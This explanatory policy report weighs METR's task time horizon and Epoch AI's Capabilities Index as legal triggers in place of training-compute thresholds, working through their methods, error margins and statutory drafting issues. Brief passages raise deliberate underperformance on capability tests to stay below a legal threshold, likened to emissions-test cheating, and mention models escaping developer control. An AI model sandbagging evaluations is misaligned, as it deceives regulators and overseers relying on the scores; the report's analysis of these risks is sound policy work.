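# Capability Indices and Task Time Horizons as Legal Triggers for AI Regulation

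## What a legal trigger asks of a capability measure

Laws on advanced AI cover only some models and developers. Lawmakers specify which ones with a legal trigger, a fact or number that, once reached, makes a legal duty apply to a model or its developer. In the European Union, California, New York and Illinois, the main number is the amount of computation used to train the model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs improve, and the largest training runs take more than 10^26 operations.

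Computing power, or compute, is an input, while legislators worry mostly about what the finished model can do. Two research organisations, METR and Epoch AI, each publish a number meant to express a model's general ability on a single scale. A legislature could in principle write one of those numbers into a statute in place of the current FLOP count, but whether that would work depends on the number's purpose in the statute.

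### The existing triggers

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* puts a model in that class if it has "high impact capabilities" according to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks used to compare AI models), or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The article's second paragraph adds that a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). So the EU's legal test is already a capability test, with compute as a shortcut.

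A developer can contest the shortcut. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The notice may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects them, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII* that include the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the size of the training data.

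Crossing the EU threshold adds four duties, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists as model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. Developers below the threshold need only technical documentation and a copyright policy. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests to developers three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

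California set its compute threshold ten times higher. SB 53, which the law firm ZwillGen describes as one of the first state laws aimed at the safety of such models, took effect in January 2026. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point. Computing power the developer later uses for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning counts towards the total. A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. SB 53 has no rebuttal procedure, and no official can extend it to a model below the compute threshold.

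Every frontier developer in California must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Only large developers face the act's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation.

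New York and Illinois copied both of California's thresholds. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, requires large developers to register with a state office and help pay its running costs, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement a first, with no counterpart in California or New York.

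Suppose two companies, each with revenue above $500 million, train models that users might not be able to tell apart, one with 9 × 10^25 operations and the other with 1.1 × 10^26. In California, the first company has no duties under SB 53, while the second must publish a framework and provide risk summaries and incident reports. If the first company then spends another 2 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, it reaches the same total as the second and takes on the same duties. Both models were above the EU's threshold from the start. The choice of threshold also determines how many developers a law covers. Using Epoch AI's estimates as of May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

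### Why lawmakers want something nearer to capability

Compute is a proxy for capability, which regulators cannot measure as easily. EU legislators acknowledged this in Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, which attributes systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities" and describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". The recital also provides for benchmarks to supplement the FLOP threshold, on condition that all such tools are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk.

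*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions built on layered proxies easily drift from their purpose. Better training methods can produce a highly capable model with compute below the legal threshold. Measuring capability directly would remove the need for compute as a proxy, but capability would still be a proxy for risk, since a capable model is not necessarily dangerous.

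California nearly adopted a capability trigger in SB 1047, the bill that preceded SB 53. The version that passed the state senate in May 2024 included a clause covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024, "as assessed using benchmarks commonly used" for general performance. Legislators later replaced the clause with a $100 million cost threshold, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The Institute's paper also points out that capability is much harder to measure than compute, and that a developer generally cannot measure it until training is over.

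Newsom then commissioned an expert review, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises legislators to provide for replacing the metric, as well as the number, when circumstances change. SB 53 partly provides for this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition so that it still covers models at the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The first report is due by 1 January 2027.

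### The two candidates

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its time horizon expresses a model's ability as a length of task. METR's researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, record how long skilled people need for each, and give the same tasks to a model. The time horizon is the task length at which they predict the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the model should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes. The unit is attractive for legislation because a layperson can picture it.

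Epoch AI, a research organisation that also compiles many of the public estimates of training compute, produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into a single score. No model has been tested on every benchmark, and the benchmarks differ in difficulty, so Epoch estimates the models' ability and the benchmarks' difficulty together, much as an examining board might rank students who sat different papers. The ECI covers a wider range of subjects than METR's tasks do, but its units have no everyday meaning, so a legislator would have to explain a given score by pointing to models that have reached it.

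None of the four laws uses either number as a trigger. SB 53 and New York's act name neither measure, the Illinois definitions rest on compute and revenue, and Article 51 refers to benchmarks in general without choosing one. Statutes elsewhere may differ. The nearest thing to official interest is a study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose identifying "high-impact capabilities" with a weighted score from several benchmarks. This score is similar to the ECI, and its use remains a proposal.

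### What the number has to be able to do

Legislatures have long experience of writing numbers into law, and the older examples make good tests for the new ones.

*Comparability over time.* A blood-alcohol limit of 0.08% refers to the same concentration of alcohol now as when legislators adopted it. An AI score may not keep its meaning, because testers retire old tasks and write new ones. If a score of 150 stood for one level of ability in 2026 and another in 2029, the law's scope would have changed without a vote. Even when the unit stays the same, a threshold can become outdated. American export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, but ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. The EU partly avoids this problem with a relative threshold, defining high-impact capabilities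 as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. Such a threshold depends more on ranking the models now on the market accurately than on keeping a scale comparable for a decade.

A legislature that wants to set a threshold above today's best models needs a测 measure that still works at that level. Trucks on American interstate highways may weigh up to 80,000 pounds, and an inspector can't enforce that limit with a scale that stops at 70,000. A benchmark reaches a similar limit when models answer nearly every question correctly, because it can no longer distinguish between them. Researchers call this saturation.

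A legal trigger needs a capability measure that is precise near the legal threshold. German police deduct 3 km/h from measured speeds below 100 km/h before they issue a fine, to give the driver the benefit of the equipment's margin of error. Capability scores also have a margin of error. Suppose a law set its threshold at a time horizon of 24 hours, and the best estimate for a model were 30 hours, with a plausible range from 12 to 75. A court might well ask whether the model was over the threshold, and the regulator could not say so with confidence, however precise the measure was elsewhere on the scale.

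A capability measure used as a legal trigger should resist manipulation. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution only while the test ran. AI developers normally want high scores because high scores sell products, but a legal trigger would give a company near the threshold a reason to want a low score. Hobbhahn and colleagues treat this as a design problem and discuss measures against companies that underperform on purpose.

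A legal trigger should track the danger that the law addresses. A driver's risk of crashing climbs with blood alcohol, which is why people respect the legal limit. A minimum driving age is more loosely connected to risk, since some seventeen-year-olds drive better than some adults. SB 53 is concerned with models giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing cyberattacks or other serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping their developer's control. A general capability score belongs in such a law only to the extent that it rises and falls with the abilities that make these harms possible.

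Others must be able to reproduce the measurement, as a second laboratory can test the same blood sample and confirm or overturn the first result. For AI, this requires access to the model, the tasks and the testing method. California law includes a version of this requirement. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* describes a yearly review in which the department must aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". The department must also favour simple determinations over complex ones, so a score that takes weeks of expert work to produce starts at a disadvantage.

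A legal trigger needs a measure that is available before the duty must apply. Developers plan their compute in advance, so SB 53 covers anyone who has begun training a model and "intends to use" more than the stated amount. The department's review must also aim for definitions that developers can apply early. A capability score is available only after some or all of the training, so it can trigger a duty that begins at release but comes too late for one meant to govern the training run.

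### Three uses of the same number

How strictly each test applies depends on what happens to a developer who crosses the line.

The lightest use of a legal trigger is to select models for scrutiny. Most of SB 53's obligations are of this kind, since they require developers to publish, report and explain. A mistake can lead to an unnecessary report or a missed model, but other parts of a law can correct both errors. The EU, for example, lets developers rebut the presumption that its threshold creates, and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. A rough measure can therefore be good enough if it is cheap to apply, is available early and catches most of the models that matter.

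A trigger that imposes safeguards has to meet a higher standard. A rule that a developer must lock down its model's parameters, or block certain answers about pathogens, should rest on evidence that the model has the relevant dangerous ability. The measure's connection to danger therefore matters most, and that is where a general score is weakest. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones the bill targeted. An index of general ability could miss such models just as a FLOP count does. The three state laws use compute to determine which developers are covered, and then require each large developer to define its own capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and describe the mitigations it applies.

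A law could also use a capability score to limit progress, by forbidding anyone to train or release a model above a certain level. None of the four laws does this. A general score would suit this purpose better than a narrow test of biological knowledge, for example, because the aim is to limit general ability. But the practical requirements would be stricter. The scale would have to keep its meaning for years and reach beyond any existing model. An error could halt a lawful project or let a forbidden one through, and developers would have an incentive to get a falsely low score so that they could continue. A ban on training would also have to rely on a forecast of the score, because the model could not be tested before it was trained.

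## How METR calculates a task-completion time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method behind METR's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, keeps the calculation but enlarges the set of tasks. A law with a threshold in hours would inherit METR's choices at each step, from selecting the tasks to fitting a curve to the results.

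### Choosing the tasks

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks from three collections. They created 66 of them to measure weak models from before 2023. Each of these is a single step of a programmer's work that takes 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take one minute to 30 hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems with a fixed time of eight hours each. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the total to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

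In one three-second task, the model must pick the shell script from four file names. In a nine-minute task, it must find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a task of about an hour, it must write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. In one eight-hour task, it must make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster without breaking it.

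Every task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. Each task must also be a single piece of work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR publishes its figures, explains that 1,000 one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could divide them up and finish in an hour. A clear example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

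These conditions exclude much of engineers' daily work. For example, no task involves talking with a colleague or client. Kwa and colleagues also rated the longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks even when the human times were the same. A time horizon therefore refers to a particular set of tasks, and the figures in other fields can differ by orders of magnitude. A statute that mentioned "tasks that take an expert 24 hours" without naming a set would leave unclear what to measure.

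### Timing the experts

METR pays people to attempt the tasks and records how long they take and whether they succeed. This record is called the human baseline. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The people were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asked them to finish as quickly as they could.

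When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If one person took an hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa, estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher.

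Failed attempts don't count towards the human time, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Kwa's reason for leaving out the failures is that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if a capable engineer gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer, so leaving out failures probably makes the human times too short.

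The choice of experts matters even more. METR's experts see each task for the first time, like a contractor on the first day of a job. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of METR's own software on a small set of real repairs. If a law measured task length by how long an experienced employee takes on a familiar project, the same model would have a far shorter horizon.

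Some tasks have no usable human time, usually because nobody attempted them or too few people succeeded. For these, METR uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts their share at 29% of the current 228 tasks. The share is much higher among tasks of eight hours or more, where METR measured human times for only 5 of 31.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an idea of how rough these task lengths are by comparing people's times with one another, and experts' estimates with times that METR measured later. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four. A legal threshold of a day or more would depend mostly on experts' estimates.

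### Running the model

By itself, a language model only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and base its next step on the results. Staff first try different scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. This is part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance in a test.

The model then attempts every task in the main set several times. Kwa and colleagues ran about eight attempts per task, and METR now runs six, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. METR grades each attempt as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance. For RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Staff check passes for cheating before counting them. The process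 takes at least one to two weeks, so a regulator couldn't expect a result as soon as a developer finished training.

The time that the model takes plays no part in the calculation.

### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for every task and a record of the model's passes and fails. It assumes that the model's chance of success falls along an S-shaped "logistic" curve as tasks get longer:

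p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The logarithm log₂ goes up by one each time its argument doubles, so going from one hour to two increases it as much as going from eight to sixteen. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half.

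For each model, METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. These two values also determine the horizon for any other success rate.

Some tasks are so similar that a model that can do one can often do the rest. METR groups related tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of a quarter, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Without the weights, being good at one heavily represented kind of problem could improve a model's result a lot.

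Until March 2026, the calculation also included an unintended penalty on steep slopes. When METR reduced the penalty to nearly zero, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, although neither the models nor the tasks had changed.

The logistic curve is a modelling choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, calls the curve a convenient form rather than a description of how a model's reasoning breaks down. METR tried eleven alternatives in its note on modelling assumptions. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by as much as 35% and raised the 80% horizon by as much as 100%.

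Much of this sensitivity comes from very easy tasks. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on them, so a few careless failures flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. The note's author tested this on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by changing all its results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Fixing careless mistakes could therefore put a model further below a legal threshold based on the 50% horizon.

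### A worked example

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to a post by tdko on the forum LessWrong. These two figures are enough to recover the curve relating task length to the model's chance of success.

At an 80% success rate, the odds of success are four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 5.48 times its 80% horizon, which is 2.454 doublings. The slope β is therefore 1.386 / 2.454, or about 0.57 per doubling of task length. Each time the task doubles in length, the model's odds of success fall by a little over 40%.

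An eight-hour task lasts 480 minutes, which is 1.81 doublings more than 137. Multiplying by the slope gives 1.02, and 1 / (1 + e^1.02) is about 0.26. GPT-5 should complete about 26% of eight-hour tasks. The same calculation gives its expected success at other lengths:

| Human time for the task | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
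| 8 hours | 26% |
| 24 hours | 13% |

A model with a horizon of about two hours completes two-thirds of one-hour tasks and a quarter of eight-hour tasks. A legislator worried about a crime that takes an expert eight hours therefore shouldn't assume that models are harmless until their horizon reaches eight hours.

The percentages are averages over many tasks, and a model's chance of success at any one task may be quite different. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Someone who uses a model for harm and retries after each failure would therefore gain less from the extra attempts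 than the average suggests. But a model with a low average could still succeed every time at the task that person needs.

### The margin of error

METR would have got a different horizon if it had chosen other tasks. Kwa and colleagues estimate how much the result might have differed with a technique called the bootstrap. A computer draws task families at random from the existing set, so that some appear more than once and others are missing. In the same way, it draws tasks from those families and recorded attempts at those tasks, then fits the curve again. The margin of error is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results from 10,000 repetitions.

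METR's table of original estimates lists a range of 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5, roughly a factor of two on either side of the estimate. With the larger set of tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the estimate rose to 214 minutes. The range is wider where there are fewer tasks. shash42's *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, where most of the frontier's progress in 2025 took place. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the specific number literally.

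METR has warned that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable when measured with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated the measurements with additional tasks that take people far longer.

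Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the figure for any one model. If the set contains too many easy tasks, every model looks better than it is, but their ranking hardly changes. Even so, Kwa sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

### What the hours refer to

A time horizon is measured in human working time, which stands for the difficulty of the task. People often mistake it for the length of time a model can work without supervision. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model could also run unattended for a week and achieve nothing, and its horizon might still be only a few minutes.

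A statute that confused a model's time horizon with its running time could cover the wrong models. A law covering any model "capable of operating autonomously for 24 hours" would include a simple program that checks a website every minute, if the program contained a small language model. The same law might exclude a much stronger model that did three days of an expert's work in an afternoon and then stopped. The text would have to refer to the time that human experts need, and specify which experts and which tasks.

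A law that uses a time horizon as a threshold would have to define its units. Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, but a calendar month has more than 700 hours, so the two readings of a "one month" threshold would differ by more than a factor of four.

### Choosing a success rate

GPT-5 has a horizon of 25 minutes at an 80% success rate and 137 minutes at 50%. At 20%, the curve gives about 12.5 hours. All three figures describe the same model on the same tasks. Lawmakers can't choose among them on statistical grounds alone, because the choice depends on how serious the consequences of a failure are and who bears them.

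If a law is about misuse, a low success rate may be enough to cause concern. A criminal who tries to rob five banks and succeeds at one has still done serious harm, and may have lost very little in the failed attempts. An 80% success rate is far too low for a law about letting AI do work on which lives depend. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only when the success rate is 98% or more. For a rule that only selects models for closer scrutiny, 50% is a reasonable convention.

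METR can't estimate the horizon at every success rate with equal confidence. Kwa calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". It comes from the same two fitted numbers as the 50% horizon, so when a model improves on very hard tasks, its 80% horizon can fall because the curve gets flatter. Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) argues that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. METR's own alternative curves suggest a much smaller error, but both suggest that the 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% horizon.

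METR cannot yet measure time horizons at very high success rates. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, which is more than METR has in total. The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If bugs made 2% of them impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

A law could also compare models with people directly. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human experts. On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. The idea has some appeal because the experts succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the longer tasks, so an 80% rule requires more of models than the experts achieved. However, a measure based on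 human reliability has to count failed attempts, which METR leaves out because it doubts that they are good evidence of difficulty.

The choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate hardly affects the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days at 50% and every 204 days at 80%, although the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. A legislature that wants reliable performance could therefore use the 50% horizon and set the threshold at about five times as many hours as it would for the 80% horizon. That threshold would cover roughly the same models without relying on the 80% figure, which is the weaker of the two.

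### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

METR plots horizons on a scale where each doubling takes up the same space, so an increase from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether such increases represent equal progress.

Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's curve assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time the time a person needs for it doubles. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing on which the ECI is also based. Under this method, a task counts as hard if only strong models complete it, however long it takes people.

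Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30, but it rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although task length increases tenfold in both cases.

To check that its method was better, the paper divided the task families into five groups, fitted the curves on four and predicted the results in the fifth. Its method was more accurate than a slightly improved version of METR's on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

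A threshold of 12 or 24 hours at 50% success is well outside the flat stretch, so this finding gives no reason to move it. The finding does affect a threshold set at 80% success, because GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies inside the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability can add many minutes to the horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily beyond the 30 hours that the tasks covered, and there may be more flat or steep stretches. Suppose a law imposed new duties at 50, 100 and 200 hours, on the theory that each doubling is an equal step in capability. Developers might find one step trivial and the next very hard, and nobody could predict which steps would be hard.

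The two statisticians also calculated each model's ability without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's figures may therefore be a good measure of relative ability even where the hours can't be taken literally. That only partly helps a legislature, because the measure's main attraction was that hours have a plain meaning.

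### Errors in the human times

METR calculates its margin of error as if the human time for each task were known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post published on LessWrong on 29 November, recalculated the horizons and doubling times without that assumption. It accounted for the small number of people who attempted each task, the failed attempts, and the tasks for which METR had only an estimate.

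The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. Their margins of error became 14% wider, and counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler also considered a systematic error, in which METR's experts as a group were faster or slower than they should have been. An error as large as the typical difference between two experts would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

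If the human completion times are all too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor too, but the doubling time stays the same.

With a factor of 2.3, a model that METR measured at 24 hours might have a true horizon anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours. METR's note on modelling describes a second error, which works in the opposite direction from the one caused by failed attempts. When estimates of task length are noisy, the longest ones tend to be too high, and correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. The note describes the size of this effect as very uncertain. Nobody has yet combined the two corrections, so it is unclear whether METR's figures for the best models are too high or too low.

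A systematic error by a factor of 2.3 would make a law apply only about five months too early or too late. That factor is about 1.2 doublings, and in Time Horizon 1.1 the horizons of models released since 2023 doubled every 131 days. A developer whose model is close to the threshold would still have a strong case for contesting the number of hours.

A legislature could avoid part of the problem by setting its threshold relative to an existing model, for example at twice the horizon of a named model on the same tasks. An error that affected all models equally would then cancel out, as long as METR didn't change the human times between the two measurements. This wouldn't help if the error grew with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests such an error could exist because METR may have given the harder tasks to its better experts. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and even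 the doubling time could be wrong. The data needed to check this aren't public, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for them.

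## How Epoch AI calculates its Capabilities Index

Unlike METR, which gives every model the same tasks, Epoch AI works from whatever benchmark results exist. Those results have large gaps because testers rarely run old models on new benchmarks or new models on old ones. The March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, so there was little to learn from testing its successors on it. Almost every model of that period would have failed at FrontierMath, a set of problems hard enough to challenge professional mathematicians. No model has a score on both benchmarks in the results that Epoch AI published.

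The ECI nevertheless puts all these models on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had been tested on every benchmark. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the research and supplied some of the researchers, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the ECI as an independent product over which Epoch has full rights.

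### The formula

The method resembles item response theory, the technique from educational testing that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. A question is hard if able students get it wrong, and a student is able if they get hard questions right. This sounds circular, but when enough students have questions in common, only a narrow range of abilities and difficulties fits the results. Epoch treats models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions:

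expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability, so a model should score 50% when C equals D. The slope α determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases.

METR's curve has the same S shape. The main difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people on each task, while Epoch infers it from the models' scores. Errors in human times therefore can't affect the ECI, but its units aren't tied to human work.

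Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 is 10 points below the difficulty, and 0.1 × −10 is −1, so its expected score is 1 / (1 + e), or 27%. A model with a capability of 150 is 10 points above the difficulty, so its expected score is 73%.

| Model's capability | Expected score on the invented benchmark |
|---|---|
| 110 | 5% |
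| 130 | 27% |
| 140 | 50% |
| 150 | 73% |
| 170 | 95% |
| 190 | 99% |

An increase from 130 to 150 raises the expected score by 46 percentage points, but an increase from 170 to 190 raises it by only about four, so the benchmark is nearly useless for distinguishing between the two strongest models in the table.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from an expected score of 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models more sharply, but only if their capability is close to 145.

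### Linking models that share no benchmark

Suppose an old model scores 27% on the invented benchmark, which puts it at 130. A later model scores 73%, which puts it at 150. The later model also takes a harder benchmark with the same slope and scores 27%, so the harder benchmark has a difficulty of 160. A new model then takes only the harder benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it at 170. The oldest and newest models are 40 points apart, though they have never taken the same test.

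Epoch's real data contain many such chains. One connects GSM8K to FrontierMath through OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American high-school maths competition. Dozens of model versions have scores on both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, but only five have scores on both OTIS Mock AIME and GSM8K. Those five scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. At those scores both curves are fairly flat, so the five models give only a loose estimate of how much harder OTIS Mock AIME is than GSM8K. Epoch has to rely on its other benchmarks for a firmer one.

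Ho and colleagues also think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest, hardest benchmarks, since few models had done well on them. A threshold far above today's best models would therefore fall on the part of the scale where Epoch has the least evidence.

### Averaging scores instead

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, calculates its Intelligence Index more simply, by averaging a model's scores on a fixed set of tests. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a 65 at one setting below maximum effort and Claude Opus 5 a 63 at maximum effort.

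An average of benchmark scores has some advantages for a law, because anyone can check it with a calculator and testing one model can't change another model's score. Epoch AI instead estimates all models' scores together, and warns that a model's ECI may shift slightly when new results arrive for other models.

However, average scores are a fair comparison only if every model takes the same benchmarks. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 120 and a hard one has a difficulty of 160, both with a slope of 0.1. A model at 140 should score 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one, for an average of 50%. A stronger model at 150 should average 61%, but if testers gave it only the hard benchmark, its average would be 27% and it would rank well below the weaker model. Epoch's formula would put the stronger model at 150 whether it took both benchmarks or only the hard one.

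An average score also has a maximum, so it rises more slowly as models approach it. In the same example, raising capability from 140 to 150 adds 11 percentage points to the average, but raising it from 180 to 190 adds fewer than four. To keep distinguishing between the best models, the firm has to introduce harder tests, and averages on the new tests aren't comparable with averages on the old ones. The ECI has no maximum, though Epoch still needs benchmarks that are hard for the best models.

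The two methods can still produce similar rankings of the best models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, and the model was also one of the top two on the ECI.

### What one point means

Epoch's formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Adding 60 points to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope. With the doubling and halving, the invented benchmark would have a difficulty of 280 and a slope of 0.05, and the model's capability would go from 130 to 260. The product would still be −1 and the expected score 27%.

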